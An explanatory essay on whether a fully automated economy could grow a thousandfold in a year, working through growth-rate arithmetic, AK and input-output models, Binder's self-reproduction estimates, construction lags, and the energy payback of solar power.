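# Could a fully automated economy grow a thousandfold in a year?

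## What would thousandfold annual growth be?

Economic growth is an increase in the goods and services that an economy produces. Economists add these up by value, correct for changes in prices, and call the total real gross domestic product (GDP) for a country, or gross world product for the planet. The world total has grown by about 3% a year since 1900 (Davidson, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, 2021), doubling every 20 to 30 years.

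Thousandfold annual growth means that an economy's output at the end of a year is 1,000 times its output at the start. Some economists and AI researchers have asked how full automation would change the pace of economic growth. In a fully automated economy, machines can do every task in production and research at competitive cost, so no output depends on human labour. In some simple models of such an economy, output multiplies by hundreds or thousands within a year.

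An economy that grew a thousandfold in a year would double almost exactly ten times, since ten doublings multiply output by 1,024. It would double about every 37 days, growing by about 78% a month, or 1.9% a day. The American economy now takes roughly a year to grow by 1.9%.

Percentages become awkward at such speeds. A thousandfold rise is growth of 99,900%, because the original 100% does not count as growth. The continuous growth rate is easier to work with. It is the number g in the formula

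output after t years = starting output × e^(g × t)

where e is about 2.718. To find g for any annual multiple, take the multiple's natural logarithm: ln 1,000 is about 6.9. To find the doubling time in years, divide 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) by g. At ordinary speeds the continuous rate and the yearly percentage hardly differ, which is why most people never need to separate them. At high speeds they come apart completely, and a continuous rate of 6.9, or 690%, describes the same economy as annual growth of 99,900%.

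| Growth in one year | Output multiplies by | Continuous rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 | 0.03 | 23 years |
| 30% | 1.3 | 0.26 | 2.6 years |
| 100% | 2 | 0.69 | 1 year |
| 900% (tenfold) | 10 | 2.3 | 110 days |
| 99,900% (thousandfold) | 1,000 | 6.9 | 37 days |

The 30% row shows what Davidson calls "explosive growth", and much of the literature uses the same threshold. The continuous growth rate for thousandfold annual growth is about 26 times higher.

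Two other figures sound like thousandfold growth but are far smaller. Growth of 1,000% adds ten times the original output, so the economy ends the year eleven times as large. Growth "a thousand times today's" could mean 1,000 times today's 3% rate, or 3,000%, which makes the economy 31 times as large. (Multiplying the continuous rate by 1,000 instead would make the economy about seven trillion times as large, so the phrase is best avoided.) The 80,000 Hours podcast also used the heading "The 1,000-fold disagreement about AI's effect on economic growth" for part of an interview with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. There, "1,000-fold" describes the gap between people's expectations, not the growth of an economy.

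Output is a rate, so measured growth also depends on whether we compare daily output or annual totals. Suppose an economy doesn't grow for a year, then grows at a continuous rate of 6.9 per year. By the end of the second year, it produces about 1,000 times as much per day as it did at the start. But because most of the increase comes late in the year, its total output for that year is only about 145 times the previous year's. If growth continues at the same rate, the annual total first rises a thousandfold in the third year.

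The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first deciding how rich a country might be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate this implies. They point out that growth of 16.6% a year makes a country ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes 45 years, compared with about 234 years at 3%. At Davidson's 3%, all the growth since 1900 comes to roughly a fortyfold increase, or a little over five doublings. A thousandfold increase in one year would need about ten doublings. American GDP was about $29 trillion in 2024, so a thousandfold increase would bring it to about $29,000 trillion.

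### Why labour limits growth today

The inputs to production include labour, which is human work, and capital, which is the durable equipment people have built to produce other things, such as machines, factories, power stations and computers. Capital wears out or goes out of date, and depreciation is the share of it lost this way each year. *The AI industrial explosion* (2026), by the physicist Damon Binder, uses American statistics in which equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and structures 2–4%. Reinvestment is the part of output that goes into new capital instead of consumption. Some of it replaces capital that has worn out, and the rest adds to the capital stock.

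A production function is a formula that turns amounts of capital and labour into an amount of output. The commonest is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α (alpha) sets how strongly output responds to capital. In a competitive economy it also equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, so economists can estimate it from the national accounts. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the theory, puts that share at 33% today. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from a labour share of 60%, which would leave about 40% for capital. An α of one third is close enough to both figures for an example.

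Suppose output, capital (machines), labour and technology all start at 1. Doubling both machines and labour doubles output, but doubling machines alone raises it only to 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. With the same workforce, doubling output takes eight times as many machines, multiplying it by ten takes a thousand times as many, and multiplying it by a thousand takes a billion times as many.

Economists call this pattern diminishing returns to capital, which Davidson illustrates with laptops. Giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would gain most from them would raise output, and a second billion would still help some people. After ten billion, another billion would make little difference, because a laptop needs a person to use it and the number of people is limited.

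Depreciation eventually stops this slowing growth altogether. If, for illustration, replacing worn-out capital in the same economy initially takes 10% of output and people reinvest 20%, the capital stock grows at first. But doubling the capital doubles the replacement needed and raises output by only 26%. Growth ends when replacement absorbs all reinvestment, which happens here once output has risen by 41%. Even if people consumed nothing and reinvested everything, output would level off at about 3.2 times its starting level. Without better technology or more workers, this economy can never grow a thousandfold.

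The obvious remedy is to add workers along with the machines, but *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, argues that labour is probably the only key input that an economy cannot readily scale up as it grows. Firms can buy more machines with this year's output, but new workers have to be born, raised and schooled, and immigration doesn't add workers to the world as a whole. Rich countries have kept growing since the Industrial Revolution mainly because technology has raised what each worker can do, by around 2% a year according to Trammell and Korinek.

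The Cobb-Douglas function may overstate how much machines can raise output. It assumes that firms can always make up for scarce labour with enough extra capital, however inefficiently. Trammell and Korinek, citing estimates from present-day economies, say that capital substitutes for labour at most that well, and perhaps less well. If it substitutes less well, output has a limit that no number of machines could raise, even a billion times as many.

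### What full automation changes

Machines could also do the workers' jobs. *Taking AGI Literally* (Cunningham, 2026), a draft essay by an economist, treats AI systems as additional workers and assumes that the effective workforce doubles every year. In the Cobb-Douglas function, with the essay's exponent of two thirds on labour, doubling labour alone raises output by 59% (the draft mistakenly says a third). The extra output pays for more capital, capital catches up with labour, and before long the whole economy roughly doubles each year.

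If machines can do all the work, reinvestment can buy labour as well as capital, and the function simplifies to Y = A × K, which economists call the AK model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* describes it as the Cobb-Douglas function with α set to 1, so output rises in proportion to capital and returns do not diminish. Capital grows each year by the amount reinvested minus the amount that wears out. If every $100 of capital produces $50 of output a year, owners reinvest half of that output, and $5 of the capital wears out, the stock grows by $25 less $5, or 20%. It grows by 20% again the next year, because the newest machine adds as much output as the first.

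So full automation removes the ceiling on growth in this model, but the growth rate still depends on how much the economy's capital produces, how much of that its owners reinvest and how fast things wear out. An economy without human workers could grow by 20% a year, or by 2%, or shrink. For thousandfold growth, the subtraction would have to come to 6.9, compared with 0.2 in the example. Cotra similarly told Wiblin, the podcast's host, that once AIs and robots do everything needed to make more AIs and robots, there is no reason to treat 2% growth as a law of nature, and they can grow as fast as their physical constraints allow. Most of the disagreement about thousandfold growth ought to be about how fast that is.

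Most forecasts consider far less than full automation. In the "extreme" scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15% a year. People still do the rest of the cognitive work, and the physical work, so the older limits still apply to much of the economy.

### Automating production and automating research

Full automation combines automated production and automated research. In automated production, machines make the goods and services, including more machines. This raises K, and the added machines produce still more output and machines. In automated research, machines find new designs and methods. This raises A, and the better technology yields more and better AI systems, which improve technology further. Every factory can use the same design at the same time, whereas a machine can work in only one factory at a time.

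If production is automated but technology doesn't improve, the economy can only make more of what it already has. In the AK model, it then grows at a constant rate, so it never reaches thousandfold annual growth if it starts below the required continuous rate of about 6.9 per year. If technology also improves steadily, the growth rate rises. In Trammell and Korinek's example, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second. A model can therefore reach thousandfold annual growth either with capital that copies itself extremely fast from the start or with slower initial growth that speeds up as technology improves.

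If only research were automated, better designs would arrive faster, but growth could still be limited because people would have to build and run the things designed, and ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone might or might not. Davidson distinguishes a little less sharply between the two. In the models in Davidson's survey, automating both gives explosive growth for realistic parameter values, while automating either one alone does so for only some realistic values. "Explosive" here means 30% a year, far short of a thousandfold.

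Estimates of how fast the economy will or could grow vary widely. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast for the United States was 2.5% a year, and experts expected around 4% if AI progresses rapidly. Moll and Imas consider 4–5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Binder calculates that, after full automation, it would be physically possible for the economy to double in about a year with existing production methods. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar, suggests that the amount of physical labour, including robots, could eventually double in weeks or even days.

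## How fast could an automated economy copy itself with existing methods?

Binder's estimate of a one-year doubling rests on tables covering hundreds of American industries, but the idea behind it already works in the AK model, where all output is a single good that owners can consume or reinvest. That economy grows at the rate

g = s × A − d

where g is the continuous growth rate, s is the share of output that owners reinvest, A is capital productivity (the value of output that one unit of capital produces in a year) and d is the share of capital that wears out in a year. The earlier example with $100 of capital had s = 0.5, A = 0.5 and d = 0.05, which gives 0.2.

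American statistics give a rough value for A. *The AI industrial explosion* counts about $34 trillion of equipment, business structures and public infrastructure for 2017, when American GDP was about $19.6 trillion. Dividing GDP by capital gives 0.58, or about 58 cents of output a year for each dollar of capital. Suppose 6% of this capital wears out each year, which is plausible for a mix of long-lived structures and shorter-lived equipment. About 13% of GDP now goes into structures, equipment and housing, according to the same paper, so the formula gives growth of 0.13 × 0.58 − 0.06, or about 1.5% a year, which is not far from the American economy's actual growth rate. If owners reinvested everything, the formula would give 0.58 − 0.06 = 0.52, and output would multiply by about 1.7 in a year.

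Americans could not get that growth today just by saving more, because with a fixed workforce A would fall as capital grew. Full automation keeps A steady as capital grows, so a very high s becomes worthwhile. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives this as the main reason an automated economy would grow so much faster than the present one, which consumes about four-fifths of its output.

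For thousandfold annual growth, g has to be 6.9. The share reinvested cannot exceed 1, and eliminating wear would add only 0.06 to g, so nearly all of the increase must come from capital productivity. If all output is reinvested, 6.9 = A − 0.06, so A has to be about 7. Every dollar of capital would have to produce about seven dollars of output a year, twelve times as much as in 2017. Capital would have to produce its own value in 52 days, whereas American capital takes about 21 months. If owners consumed half of the output, A would have to be about 14.

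### From one good to many

In a real economy, not every output can become every kind of capital. A factory that makes lathes also needs buildings, electricity and steel, and extra lathes can't replace them. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to record such dependencies, industry by industry. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which such an economy's capital can make more of itself if all output is reinvested. This is called the self-reproduction rate, or von Neumann growth rate.

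An invented economy with two industries, machinery and construction, shows how the calculation works. To produce $1 of output a year, the machinery industry needs $1 of machinery and $2 of buildings. The construction industry needs $1 of machinery and no buildings, because its people (or robots) work outdoors. Nothing wears out, and neither industry uses up materials.

Suppose one industry makes machinery and another makes buildings, each producing $1 million a year. Together they need $2 million of machinery and $2 million of buildings to operate. Each year they add half as much of each as they already have, so the whole economy can grow at a continuous rate of 0.5 per year without changing its proportions.

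Now suppose the machinery industry produces $1.5 million a year and construction only $0.5 million. Total output is the same as before, but the machinery industry needs $3 million of buildings and construction adds only $0.5 million a year, so the stock of buildings grows at 0.17 per year. Much of the new machinery then has no building to house it. No mix of the two industries lets both stocks grow together faster than 0.5 per year.

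The best mix of outputs is an eigenvector of the table of capital requirements. Multiplying the outputs (1, 1) by the table gives the required stocks, (2, 2), which have the same proportions but are twice as large. That factor of 2 is the eigenvalue. It is a length of time, because the capital stock equals two years of output, and the growth rate is one divided by it. If a table has no negative entries and every industry depends, directly or indirectly, on every other, the Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that exactly one mix of all-positive outputs keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table, and that this mix has the largest eigenvalue.

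With materials and wear included, the output of every industry has to cover three uses:

x = M x + D x + g B x

Here x is the list of outputs, one number for each industry. M records the materials and services that each industry uses up per dollar of output, D the capital it has to replace each year, and B the stock of capital it needs. Rearranging gives

(I − M − D)⁻¹ B x = (1/g) x

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. The combined table on the left shows how much the whole supply chain must produce, down to the ore and electricity, to equip one more dollar of yearly output. Its largest eigenvalue is again a time, and dividing one by it gives the self-reproduction rate. With a single good and no materials, the equation shrinks back to g = A − d, the earlier formula with everything reinvested.

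### Binder's calculation

Binder fills in M from the US government's 2017 tables, which track 402 industries. He uses the 398 categories in which a good matches the industry that makes it. B and D come from government estimates of each industry's equipment and structures and how quickly they lose value. He also counts highways, water systems and public power stations as capital, because private industry depends on them. He sets household consumption and exports to zero.

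If labour is free and plants run as they do now, *The AI industrial explosion* puts the self-reproduction rate at 0.61 per year, which means doubling every 1.1 years. This is close to the rate of 0.52 per year from the one-good formula.

Because robots and computers cost money, Binder adds them as two more industries. He assumes that a humanoid robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers, because it works around the clock. For the computing needed to replace human thinking, he uses Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that about 10¹⁵ calculations a second would plausibly match a human brain. On that estimate, one server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 workers, partly because they work only part of the week. The server costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre. Each worker costs $70,000 a year, so the server pays for itself in under three weeks (about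 a week, according to the post's main text). Including the cost of robots and computers lowers the growth rate only from 0.61 to 0.56. If they cost ten times as much, it falls to 0.33.

The rate also depends on how many hours plants run, because a factory that runs twice as many hours needs half as much capital for the same output. The table gives Binder's growth rates per year (g), followed in brackets by the annual multiple of output, calculated here as e^g.

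| How plants run | Free labour | Robots and computing at central cost | Ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 (1.84) | 0.56 (1.75) | 0.33 (1.39) |
| Full capacity, existing shifts | 0.77 (2.16) | 0.72 (2.05) | 0.42 (1.52) |
| Around the clock, with maintenance stops | 0.85 (2.34) | 0.79 (2.20) | 0.46 (1.58) |
| Every hour of the week, no stops | 1.38 (3.97) | 1.26 (3.53) | 0.69 (1.99) |

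The last row is a theoretical limit, since cutting tools wear out and equipment has to cool. Binder expects a robot economy to operate between the last two rows. Running machines harder may wear them out sooner, an effect the table doesn't include. If wear rose in proportion to output, the 1.38 would fall to about 1.29.

Even at the theoretical limit, output grows only about fourfold in a year. Longer hours cannot raise this to a thousandfold, because there are no more hours to add.

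An economy growing at these rates would have a very different mix of output from the American one. At today's prices, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robot manufacturing would make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. Most services that people buy would vanish, since they contribute nothing to making more machines. The rates in the table apply to an economy that already has this mix, and *The AI industrial explosion* finds that the United States would need several years to get there.

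Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using coarser tables of 45 industries, and got similar results. Germany had the lowest figure, 0.39, and France had 0.68, which means output would multiply by about 1.5 a year in Germany and 2 in France. The average was 0.54, the same as the American figure by this method. Binder sets aside Ireland, at 1.14, because multinational companies book profits there that its factories did not earn, and Britain, at 0.92, because its capital data look faulty. Even Ireland's inflated figure would only triple output in a year. Forethought's tentative estimate, reached by other methods, is similar. With present physical technology and abundant AI thinking, the number of robots might double in about a year.

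All these rates are maximums because they assume that all output is reinvested. Binder calculates that the economy would double every 20 months if owners reinvested half. Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion to be possible but says very little about how likely it is. An input-output table records what industries need and can't show what their owners will choose to do. Binder argues separately that such an explosion would be very hard to prevent, because countries could build an automated economy almost anywhere and the profits would tempt at least one of them to do it.

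### Changing the recipes

The calculation so far keeps every industry's 2017 methods and replaces the workers with robots. But firms chose those methods when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap. In an automated economy, labour would cost very little, while capital tied up in a slow project could be doubling elsewhere. *The AI industrial explosion* therefore next lets the methods change, but only to ones that industry uses now or has used in the past.

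The starting point for these changes is a rate of 0.68 per year. It assumes that plants run around the clock, and it includes the cost of robots and computing and construction delays as short as any builders have achieved so far.

The simplest change is to stop building things that only human workers need. A mine without miners needs no canteen, payroll department or head office, and its trucks need no driver's cab. Offices account for the largest savings. Removing these things raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88. Binder is more confident of this step than of any other, though some of his numbers are guesses. He can't say how much legal and accounting work exists only to manage human staff, and he applies a flat 10% saving to vehicles and industrial buildings that are partly designed around people.

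Better management would speed up growth a little. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI managers could close about a third of that gap, because the rest reflects things like location, pricing and measurement error. Part of the gain would come from saving labour, which would matter little because labour would already be nearly free.

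Shorter-lived capital could matter more. At an interest rate of 5%, a machine that lasts 30 years is worth paying extra for. In an economy that doubles every year, output would grow about a billionfold in that time, so whatever the machine produced near the end would be a negligible part of the total. Building a cheaper machine and replacing it soon would be better. How much cheaper it could be depends on the equipment. A foundation, for example, has to carry its load however briefly the building stands. The limits Binder uses for each type of capital are estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and he says they are not based on measurements.

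Industries could also use more labour and less machinery. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of today's wage, so it would often be profitable to use many more of these artificial workers with simpler equipment. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms make this kind of switch. It is zero if the proportions of labour and machinery are fixed, and higher if firms can change them easily. But economists estimate it from small changes in wages, and Binder has to extrapolate to a fall of more than 90%. He warns readers not to take the resulting numbers too seriously.

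All four changes together raise the rate to 1.28 per year, or to 1.41 if every type of capital can be made as cheaply as Claude's limits allow.

Historical data fit the idea that labour-intensive methods copy themselves faster. American input-output tables go back to 1947, and Binder finds that the self-reproduction rate with free labour has more than halved since then. Over those decades, industry replaced workers with machines. This raised output per worker, but it also raised the capital needed per unit of output, and only the capital matters once labour is almost free. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment could suit a robot economy better than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery.

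Binder then lets the economy pick the cheapest method for each good from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. If it picks a 1972 aluminium smelter, it must also accept 1972 construction methods. Only the 2017 economy can make robots and computers. Of the 398 categories, 97 are similar enough across the years to compare. Some of these, such as electricity, can be matched across the tables in physical units. Others have changed more, and the least certain comparisons rely on sales adjusted for inflation.

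The next table shows the results side by side. The multiples and the years to a thousandfold increase are calculated from Binder's rates with the formulas given earlier.

| Methods | Rate per year | Output multiplies in a year by | Years to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 2.0 | 10.2 |
| The same, without facilities for people | 0.88 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| All four changes to 2017 methods | 1.28–1.41 | 3.6–4.1 | 4.9–5.4 |
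| Older methods for the most comparable goods, no facilities for people | 1.12 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Older methods for all 97 goods, plus better management and short-lived capital | 1.69–1.84 | 5.4–6.3 | 3.8–4.1 |
| Thousandfold annual growth | 6.9 | 1,000 | 1 |

Binder's overall estimate of the growth rate is 1 to 2 per year, which doubles output every four to eight months. He doubts that existing or past methods could go much higher. At 2 per year, output multiplies by 7.4 in a year and takes about three and a half years to grow a thousandfold. At the better-supported rates of 0.88 and 1.12, output multiplies by two or three in a year.

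### How reliable is the method?

Existing methods could allow thousandfold annual growth only if Binder's 2017 tables overstate the capital that industry needs by a factor of roughly ten. The tables have faults, but it is hard to find one that large, and correcting several of them would lower the estimated growth rate.

These estimates describe averages. The government reports capital for only about 70 broad industries, so each of the 398 categories inherits the figure for its group. Finer detail seems to raise the estimated growth rate somewhat. With free labour, the American growth rate is 0.54 using 45 industries, 0.57 using 71 and 0.61 using 398, although the 45-industry version also uses different capital data. Coarse tables average together industries that need a lot of capital and industries that need little, and a fast-growing economy would favour those that need little where it could.

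The entries are also in dollars, while growth here means physical output. If machinery in the two-industry example doubled in price, the entries would change but the growth rate would still be 0.5, because the machinery industry's output and everyone's stock of machinery would be revalued together. Using dollars is a problem when one category contains different things, because the table treats a dollar's worth of conveyor belts and a dollar's worth of chip-making machines as interchangeable.

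Another difficulty is that Binder uses net values, which mark machines down as they age. If a ten-year-old lathe is worth a third of its original price but still cuts almost as much metal, the tables make capital look more productive than new capital is. A fast-growing economy would consist almost entirely of new machines, so it could grow more slowly than calculated, although machines that keep working well would also need replacing less often.

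The cost of computing could change the answer much more. In Binder's table, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips cuts the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.33 and lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1, although he writes that such a rise would not affect growth significantly. Carlsmith's range for the computing power needed to match the brain covers four orders of magnitude. At 100 times the central estimate, replacing $1 of yearly wages would take about $5 of data centre. If a data centre lost 15–20% of its value each year, making up that loss would cost $0.75 to $1 a year, about as much as the human worker. Such machines might barely meet the definition of full automation, since they could compete with people on cost, but the economy would have little left over for growth. Binder expects this stage to be short, because the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has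 been falling quickly.

Some readers of the original post worried more about chip production. One argued that advanced chips were plausibly the main bottleneck, because chipmaking is extremely complex and equipment takes a long time to arrive. Doubling production every year with current technology might be hard however much anyone spent, though the shortage might appear only after several doublings. Another reader suggested that the problem could affect only the most advanced chips, which depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and that production of older kinds would be easier to scale up.

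Binder, replying as djbinder, said that chips are too small a share of the capital to hold back an economy already organised for growth, and that a larger chip industry could compensate for long lead times. He added that he had not looked into it in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a broader category. This is plausible because the tables give chipmakers the average capital needs of a wider group of electronics firms. They also rest on the assumption that doubling an industry's inputs doubles its output, which the readers dispute. If the readers are right, growth would be slower than Binder calculates, at least until chipmakers caught up or AI systems learned to manage with simpler chips.

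## How fast could better technology make it grow, and for how long?

Even Binder's upper estimate for existing methods, 2 per year, is well below the 6.9 required for thousandfold annual growth. Better technology could raise capital productivity, for example through lighter machines that do the same work. But factories and machines also take time to build, and this delay holds back growth more when the economy is growing faster.

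### Why delays matter more at high speed

The production lag is the time between committing resources to new capital and that capital starting to produce. Suppose that owners reinvest all output, nothing wears out, and a is capital productivity. Without a lag, the economy grows at rate a. With a lag, the machines that start work today came out of the output of an earlier, smaller economy. If the economy grows at rate g, its output was smaller then by a factor of e^(−g × lag), so Binder writes the growth rate as

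g = a × e^(−g × lag)

The growth rate appears on both sides because faster growth makes the earlier economy smaller compared with today's. Turning the equation round gives the capital productivity that a given growth rate needs:

a = g × e^(g × lag)

For thousandfold annual growth, g is 6.9. If the lag is a year, output multiplies by 1,000 during the wait, so a has to be 6.9 × 1,000, or about 6,900. Capital would have to produce its own value every 76 minutes. The table, calculated here from the same equation, shows how quickly the requirement falls with shorter lags.

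| Production lag | Output multiplies during the lag by | Capital productivity needed (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6.9 |
| One month | 1.8 | 12 |
| Three months | 5.6 | 39 |
| Six months | 32 | 218 |
| One year | 1,000 | 6,900 |

For comparison, American capital productivity in 2017 was about 0.58.

When the lag is much shorter than the doubling time, output barely changes during the wait, so g stays close to a and doubling capital productivity nearly doubles the growth rate. For long lags, it helps to take logarithms, which gives g = ln(a/g) / lag. Productivity appears only inside the logarithm, while the lag divides the whole expression. With a six-month lag, raising a tenfold from 10 to 100 raises g only from 2.7 to 5.7. From there, doubling a to 200 would raise g to 6.8, but halving the lag instead would raise it to 9.4.

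Delays are a fairly minor problem at the growth rates Binder calculates for existing methods. *The AI industrial explosion* starts from 0.79 per year, for plants that run around the clock with maintenance stops, and adds separate lags for structures and equipment. If both take six months, growth falls to 0.58. The one-line equation gives 0.59, so it approximates the full calculation well at these speeds. If structures take two years and equipment takes six months, growth is still 0.46. A six-month delay reduces this economy's growth by about a quarter, but it would multiply the productivity needed for thousandfold growth by 32.

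Most factories take one to two years to build. Binder's example of the best current practice for large factories is Tesla's in Shanghai, which took 168 days. He thinks robot crews working day and night could plausibly build one in three to six months. The effective lag is shorter than the construction time because builders don't commit all the materials on the first day. He takes it to be about half the construction time.

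At thousandfold growth, the required value of a depends heavily on when builders spend the money. If every piece of capital took 168 days to build and builders paid for everything at the start, a would have to be 166. If they spread the spending evenly, a would have to be 23 (calculated by averaging e^(−g × lag) over the construction period), which is still 40 times the 2017 figure. Equipment usually arrives sooner than buildings, so a real economy would need a somewhat lower a, but construction would probably still have to take weeks.

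Chip plants are harder to expand quickly. Epoch AI says in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that new large data centres and additional chip factories take several years to build. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by a specialist in chip yields, cites an industry projection that capacity for the most advanced chips will grow by 14% a year. The specialist expects AI to make planning and facility design ten times faster, but that work is only part of the time it takes to add capacity.

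Binder leaves queues out of his lags. A power transformer can take years to arrive, but making it takes only about three months, and the rest of the wait is due to the backlog of orders. Ignoring the backlog seems reasonable for an economy that has already expanded its transformer industry, but not for one that is only starting to. Other waits have physical causes. Concrete has to set, furnace linings have to cure, and an advanced chip spends about 90 days going through its factory. An economy growing a thousandfold in a year would reach five and a half times its starting size while the chip was being made. Binder assumes AI could cut the chip's processing time to about a third, but output would still grow by about three-quarters in that time.

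### From robot factories to nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, expect growth to speed up in three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, perhaps by watching through phone cameras and giving each person advice. Better workers might double output, better-run firms might triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs might double it again, for a one-time gain of about tenfold. The last doubling looks generous, because adding workers without adding machines brings diminishing returns.

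In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build factories that make more robots. A set of factories can reproduce itself as a whole, so no single robot has to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial speed in two ways. One uses American manufacturing, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note has billions instead of trillions, which doesn't affect the ratio). At that rate, it would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. This is a capital productivity of 0.48, compared with the earlier 0.58. They think better management by AI could make production two to four times as fast.

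The other estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. Working day and night at twice the average labourer's productivity, it would do about $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes that the robot's makers can use existing factories and spread their cost over many years. New factories built in a hurry would cost far more, which lengthens the doubling time to one or two years, and savings on office work shorten it to about a year. The main text uses that figure, though the appendix concludes with "a few years". Even an economy that doubled every year would take ten years to grow a thousandfold.

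Robots would then get cheaper as factories made more of them, and doublings would speed up. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at the scale of atoms. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings. Ten weeks of these would be enough for a thousandfold increase. A full year would multiply output several quadrillion times, so they could not last that long.

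The evidence for such speeds comes from how fast living things reproduce. Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar worry that anything so simple could not go on to build complex machines, so they look at animals with brains instead. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days under ideal conditions, and rats in about six weeks. An economy that doubled as fast as rats would grow roughly 400-fold in a year, short of a thousandfold.

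Davidson and Hadshar's argument doesn't support their claim that days or weeks is an upper bound on the speed of robot doublings. If fly populations can double in days, the fastest possible replicator can double at least that fast. To establish an upper bound, they would need a reason why machines couldn't double faster than flies, and evolution did not select for the fastest possible factory.

A reader of Forethought's note objected that a solar-powered factory would take longer to copy itself than the note suggests, because of the energy involved. The objection has some force, because flies and rats in good conditions eat food that plants have already made, whereas an automated economy has to build its own power supply. The animals show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly when someone feeds them, but not how fast an industrial economy could do it.

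An engineer who commented on Binder's series had made a cruder estimate of the same kind, for a machine shop that makes all its own machines. With human staff, the shop would double in about a year. Running it day and night and using shorter-lived equipment would help, but the largest gain would come from making everything five times smaller. A cutting tool moving at the same speed crosses a part one-fifth as long in one-fifth of the time, so most processes would run five times faster. With these changes, the shop would double in about five weeks and grow about 1,400-fold in a year.

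Small machines make small products, each with 1/125 of the mass of the full-sized version. The engineer proposed letting the tiny economy multiply first, then using a small part of it to make full-sized goods. This could work, since machines can make machines somewhat larger than themselves. But ovens, electric motors and anything that depends on heat spreading through a material don't speed up in the same way. A miniature shop also uses more power for its weight, because it handles more material per kilogram of machinery, and smaller solar panels don't collect more sunlight per square metre. The five-week figure therefore depends on a power supply that can also double in five weeks.

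### A power supply that doubles in weeks

The fourth part of *The AI industrial explosion* covers how fast the power supply could copy itself with much better technology. It uses the energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to produce the energy needed to build it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has an energy payback time of ten days. If all its energy went into making more panels, the number of panels could grow by at most 10% a day, which would double it in about a week.

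Today's solar power would allow only much slower growth. In Binder's version of the American economy with everything electrified, solar power has a payback time of about 1.6 years, counting the whole supply chain. This limits growth to 0.64 per year, however productive other industries become.

Producing materials more efficiently would not help much. Chemistry sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum, a ratio that has barely improved in decades. So Binder saves energy mainly by using less material. Most of a present-day panel's mass protects it outdoors for decades, but an economy that doubles in weeks needs a panel to last only a year.

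Binder's panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Machines roll it out across the ground and fix it with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskites, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly, and each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Iron-air batteries store power for the night by turning iron ore into iron, and release it as the iron rusts. Nobody has yet produced this type of panel on a large scale, and researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours. If that catalyst failed, Binder expects that simpler ones would lower the battery's efficiency only from about 55% to 50%.

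The table shows his limits for a version with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. The first two doubling times are calculated here from his rates.

| What the calculation includes | Highest growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels, power lines and batteries | 35 | 7 days |
| The same, with processing delays | 29 | 9 days |
| Also the factories that make them, without delays | 20 | 13 days |
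| Factories and delays | 16 | 16 days |
| Today's kinds of factory, without delays | 7.8 | 32 days |
| Thousandfold annual growth | 6.9 | 37 days |

Factories make such a difference because a fast-growing economy has little time to spread the energy used to build them over what they produce. A slow-growing economy can spread a smelter's construction energy over decades of aluminium, but if the economy doubles every two weeks, most smelters are only a few weeks old. Binder's smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build and produces aluminium containing about 62 terajoules of energy a year, so it takes 16 days to process as much energy as was used to build it. Today's aluminium industry takes 38 days. Claude estimated the sizes of the plants in the design, and most come out between one and six times lighter than their present-day equivalents.

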